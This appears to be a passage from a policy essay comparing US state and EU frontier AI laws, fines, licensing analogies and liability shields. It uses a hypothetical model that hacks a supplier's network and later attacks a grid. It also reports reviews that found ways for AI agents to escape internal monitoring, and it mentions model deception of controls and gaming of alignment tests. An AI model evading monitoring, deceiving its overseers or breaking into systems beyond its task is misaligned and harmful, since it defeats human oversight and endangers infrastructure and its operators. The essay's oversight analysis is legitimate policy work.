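Rules that apply before harm occurs bind a developer regardless of its assets or whether anyone could sue it, so Shavell's tests favour them for catastrophes. The enacted frontier laws make little use of that advantage. California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe dangers, but only the European Union lets officials act on those descriptions.

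### One dangerous model, from training to release

The model in the earlier example can break into industrial control systems and eventually attacks an electricity grid. Suppose its developer trains it in 2028, when the frontier rules of all three states and the EU will apply.

Training begins in February, and no state requires the developer to tell anyone. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU's computing threshold, so European officials know that a large model is coming but not what it can do.

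In April the developer's own tests reveal the hacking ability. The state laws require the developer to follow its framework, which might forbid any use of such a model until the safeguards improve, or might let the work continue with extra monitoring. Either would be legal. The discovery is not a reportable incident. According to Akerman, a law firm, Illinois counts four kinds of incident, and California uses the same list:

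- unauthorised access to the model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A dangerous skill that appears in a test doesn't count as any of these. Whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would let a worried employee report it to officials, but New York has no such rules.

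In May the developer's engineers start using the model to write code. In June the model breaks into a supplier's network while trying to finish a task. The break-in injures no one and involves no deception, so the states don't require a report of it either, although it is the best warning anyone will get. They probably wouldn't have required reports of the 2026 break-ins, since none is known to have injured anyone.

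The states receive a confidential summary of the developer's assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. But an official who reads that a model can hack control systems can't order the developer to act. The developer's compliance framework may not help much either. Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic's framework makes no binding commitments on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

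The public first learns of the danger in September, when the developer releases the model with a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. In November a customer's copy of the model attacks the grid. An Illinois auditor also visits during the year, but the developer could pass the audit if the framework allowed the release.

| Month | Event | State laws | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Training starts | Neither reveal nor stop | Reveals only that a large model exists |
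| April | Tests find the danger | Neither, unless an employee speaks up | Neither, unless the Commission asks |
| June | Break-in during internal use | A confidential summary may reveal it later | May require a report within five days; power to intervene disputed |
| September | Release | Reveal the danger to the public, can't stop the release | Officials can test, restrict or withdraw the model |
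| November | Attack on the grid | Require an incident report | Requires a report within two days; officials can order a recall |

The EU's advantage depends on someone at the AI Office noticing the danger. The Commission does not approve models before release, so unless it has already intervened, the developer can start selling the model while officials are still reading its documents.

### Making a danger visible and controlling it

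Disclosure can still prevent harm if someone else acts on it. A utility could refuse to connect the model to its network, an insurer could exclude it from coverage, and journalists could embarrass the developer into waiting. But none of them has to act, and the developer would already have used the model internally for three months before the first summary reached a state official. Officials who have no power to block a model must improvise, as the Trump administration did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

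There is also an argument for starting with disclosure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests without making them any safer. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, and that standards can't develop while outsiders have to trust companies' private judgments. If so, an official licensing models today would have trouble deciding which ones to refuse. The argument supports publishing much more evidence than the short summaries the state laws require.

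### Fines and the cost of waiting

Suppose the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, and delaying the September release by three months to fix the model would cost it $900 million in profit. Its framework forbids the release, but the developer goes ahead anyway.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Share of the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.1% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.1% |
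| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.3% |
| European Union | $600 million (3% of turnover) | 67% |

The developer earns $1 million every 26 minutes. Alphabet, which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, earns that much in about 90 seconds. Prosecutors could charge several violations at once, but it would take hundreds for the state fines to cost this developer as much as the delay.

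Even the European fine costs the developer less than waiting. An order to withdraw the model would probably be a stronger deterrent, because the developer would also lose the profit. The first version of the FRONTIER Act combined suspensions with fines of up to $10 million a day for a developer that defied one. Over three months, the fines could have reached $900 million, which equals the cost of waiting in this example.

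A developer in California can also avoid the fine by rewriting its framework before the release. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification.

Developers have reasons besides fines to obey the safety laws. If a developer broke its own framework, that would be useful evidence for the grid's owner in a $2 billion negligence suit. Developers also sometimes slow down without a legal order. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. The size of the fine matters most for a developer that wouldn't slow down voluntarily.

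### Who does the checking

In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state emergency management agencies, which usually handle wildfires, floods and storms. Akerman observes that Illinois's law relies on the AI expertise of private auditors because the state may not have enough of its own. The EU's AI Office has more power than these state agencies but few staff to use it.

Enforcement may remain underfunded even where politicians agree on the goal. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls, yet Congress left the bureau short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems. New York and Illinois have partly avoided this problem by charging developers for supervision.

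Akerman is unsure whether enough private auditors will be ready by 2028. But demand will be small, since the firm estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies.

### What METR's reviews found and missed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, with very different amounts of access.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the OpenAI exercise, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks examining how the company monitors its own AI agents. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found new ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring,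 according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

An Illinois audit might have missed all of this. If OpenAI promised in its framework only to monitor its agents, an auditor could confirm that a monitoring system existed without trying to defeat it.

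The October review of Anthropic was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report on whether its models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The finding offers limited reassurance because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

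In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more private data and concerns the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time the review came out, sixteen weeks after that date, Anthropic had released newer models. In a companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped rival developers. As a result, readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

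Outside reviewers also catch simpler errors. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

Sometimes a company finds a problem while preparing for a reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

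Since 15 October, a six-person METR team has had nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk staff (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Reading the 9.2 million records at one a minute would take the six of them about 13 years of full-time work, so they will have to rely on AI, perhaps including Anthropic's own models, to choose what they read.

The pseudonymous commentator Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that a financial auditor in that position would probably have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence counts against the claim that it is biased, but the objection that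 it lacks authority is sound. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see documents, so a developer won't be able to refuse access to all auditors, though it can still hire a different one the next year.

### Prior approval for medicines, aircraft and reactors

Thalidomide provides good evidence that prior approval can prevent a disaster. A West German company began selling the drug, a sedative, in 1957, when the country had no system for approving drugs before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review a drug's safety before it could be sold. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data until the manufacturer withdrew its application. Thalidomide caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States, where doctors had received samples.

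In 1962 Congress also began requiring proof that drugs work. Sam Peltzman, the economist whose model of regulation appears earlier, estimated in a 1973 study that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterward, and that patients lost more from the delay than they gained from the requirement. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain in those years, so the American law can't explain the whole decline. People who died waiting for a useful drug are harder to identify than the victims of a bad one, and a regulator rarely gets blamed for their deaths.

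Approved products can still turn out to be dangerous. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. FDA approval did not prevent patients from suing, and Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle their lawsuits.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The FAA could at least ground every 737 MAX in the country, which state officials can't do with a dangerous AI model. Commercial flying is still extremely safe, but it is hard to separate the effect of certification from that of pilot training,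 incident reports and public crash investigations.

Prior approval is slow and expensive in nuclear power. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design, and the regulator reviewed it from 2017 to 2023 before certifying it. A frontier AI developer could easily afford $500 million, but its model would be obsolete after a six-year review. A workable AI licensing review would have to take weeks, which leaves little time to look for dangers that nobody has seen before.

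AI licensing would also have to handle frequent updates. A drug stays the same after approval, but Ball observes that developers update their models almost weekly. Officials would have to review each update or let developers decide which ones need review. The second option would be much faster, but it would repeat part of the arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX.

### Objections to stronger rules

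Ball doubts that a government regulator could keep up with AI companies, because agencies are slow to adopt new technology and would need AI to supervise AI. He concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have hired capable staff. The OpenAI exercise also suggests that a few skilled people can learn a lot if a company gives them access, so a regulator may need that access more than it needs a large staff.

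Rules can also become outdated. Ball recalls that several computing thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the initial run that the thresholds measured. He would regulate the company and all its models, which the state laws already do in part through their revenue thresholds. A requirement that a developer keep its own safety plan current is less likely to become outdated than a fixed list of tests, but it lets the developer decide what the plan contains.

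Established companies might benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The state frontier laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from the main duties, but a licence with costs like NuScale's would not avoid it. Ball worries more about other industries. He expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to press a central regulator to limit AI products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. A regulator with a narrow mandate over catastrophic risks could more easily refuse such requests.

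The remaining worry is that customers may assume a model is safe because its developer has complied with the law, when the developer has only published a plan and followed it. An audit could make this worse if people read a report on compliance as a judgment about safety. The danger is greatest where the law also treats compliance as a reason to excuse the developer from paying for harm.

### Linking safety duties to lawsuits

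The simplest way to combine liability and safety laws is to let courts use the duties in safety laws as evidence of what reasonable care required, as they already do with other statutes.

The frontier laws make this awkward because developers write much of the standard themselves. If a developer promises in its framework to run a specific test before every release and then skips it, the grid's owner can cite that promise. A vague framework gives the owner very little to cite, so lawyers will probably advise developers to be vague. Akerman adds that it is an open question whether private parties can use violations of the Illinois law to support other claims, such as consumer protection claims.

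In American law on medical products, regulatory approval can shield a manufacturer from many lawsuits or leave it open to them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had ruled that the most rigorous form of FDA approval for medical devices blocks many state-law claims. A patient whose heart device had this approval may therefore have no case if it fails, even though a patient harmed by an approved drug would have one.

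Texas's HB 149 links care and compliance, but only in suits the attorney general brings under the law. In those suits, the court presumes that the company took reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. A company also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. This defence rewards companies for looking for problems, whereas a developer was safer under the Illinois shield bill if it did not look. The presumption of reasonable care applies only to the duties in HB 149, so it does not affect an injured person's negligence suit.

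California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have received protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

Ball's proposal is similar. Governments would authorise several private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants the bodies to compete, since he sees no reason to give one regulator a monopoly. They could also pass safety information between developers that might fear antitrust suits if they shared it directly. But developers would prefer a lenient certifier, so competition could push standards down. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the proposal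 would depend heavily on whether they worked.

### When the trade weakens deterrence

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hacker will use a developer's model to do $2 billion of damage to a power grid. The certifier requires $30 million of safety work, which cuts the chance to 3%. The developer also knows of a $10 million precaution that isn't on the certifier's list and would cut the chance further, to 2%.

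| Arrangement | Chance of attack if victims always win their suits | Chance of attack if they win 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 2% | 5% |
| Certification in exchange for a shield | 3% | 3% |
| Compulsory certification, with liability kept | 2% | 3% |

If victims always win, the developer takes both measures without any certifier, because they save it $40 million and $20 million in expected damages. A shield removes its reason to pay for the second measure, so the trade makes an attack more likely. If victims win only 40% of the time, the measures save the developer $16 million and $8 million, less than they cost, so it takes neither. The trade then makes the grid safer, because the developer does what the certifier requires to get the shield. The developer would join in both cases, so developers signing up would not show that the trade was a good one.

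Keeping liability is at least as safe as the shield in both columns, but the law would have to require the developer to get certified, since it would no longer get anything in return. Keeping liability also leaves victims with a claim against the developer. Under the shield, the grid's owner would instead have to pursue the hacker, who probably couldn't pay $2 billion.

The trade therefore weakens deterrence most for accidents that courts handle well, such as the hospital's corrupted records, and least for catastrophes that the developer could never pay for. A shield limited to catastrophes could be worth granting to a developer that accepted inspections like the one at OpenAI, if an official could stop a release when inspectors found a problem and a separate fund compensated victims.
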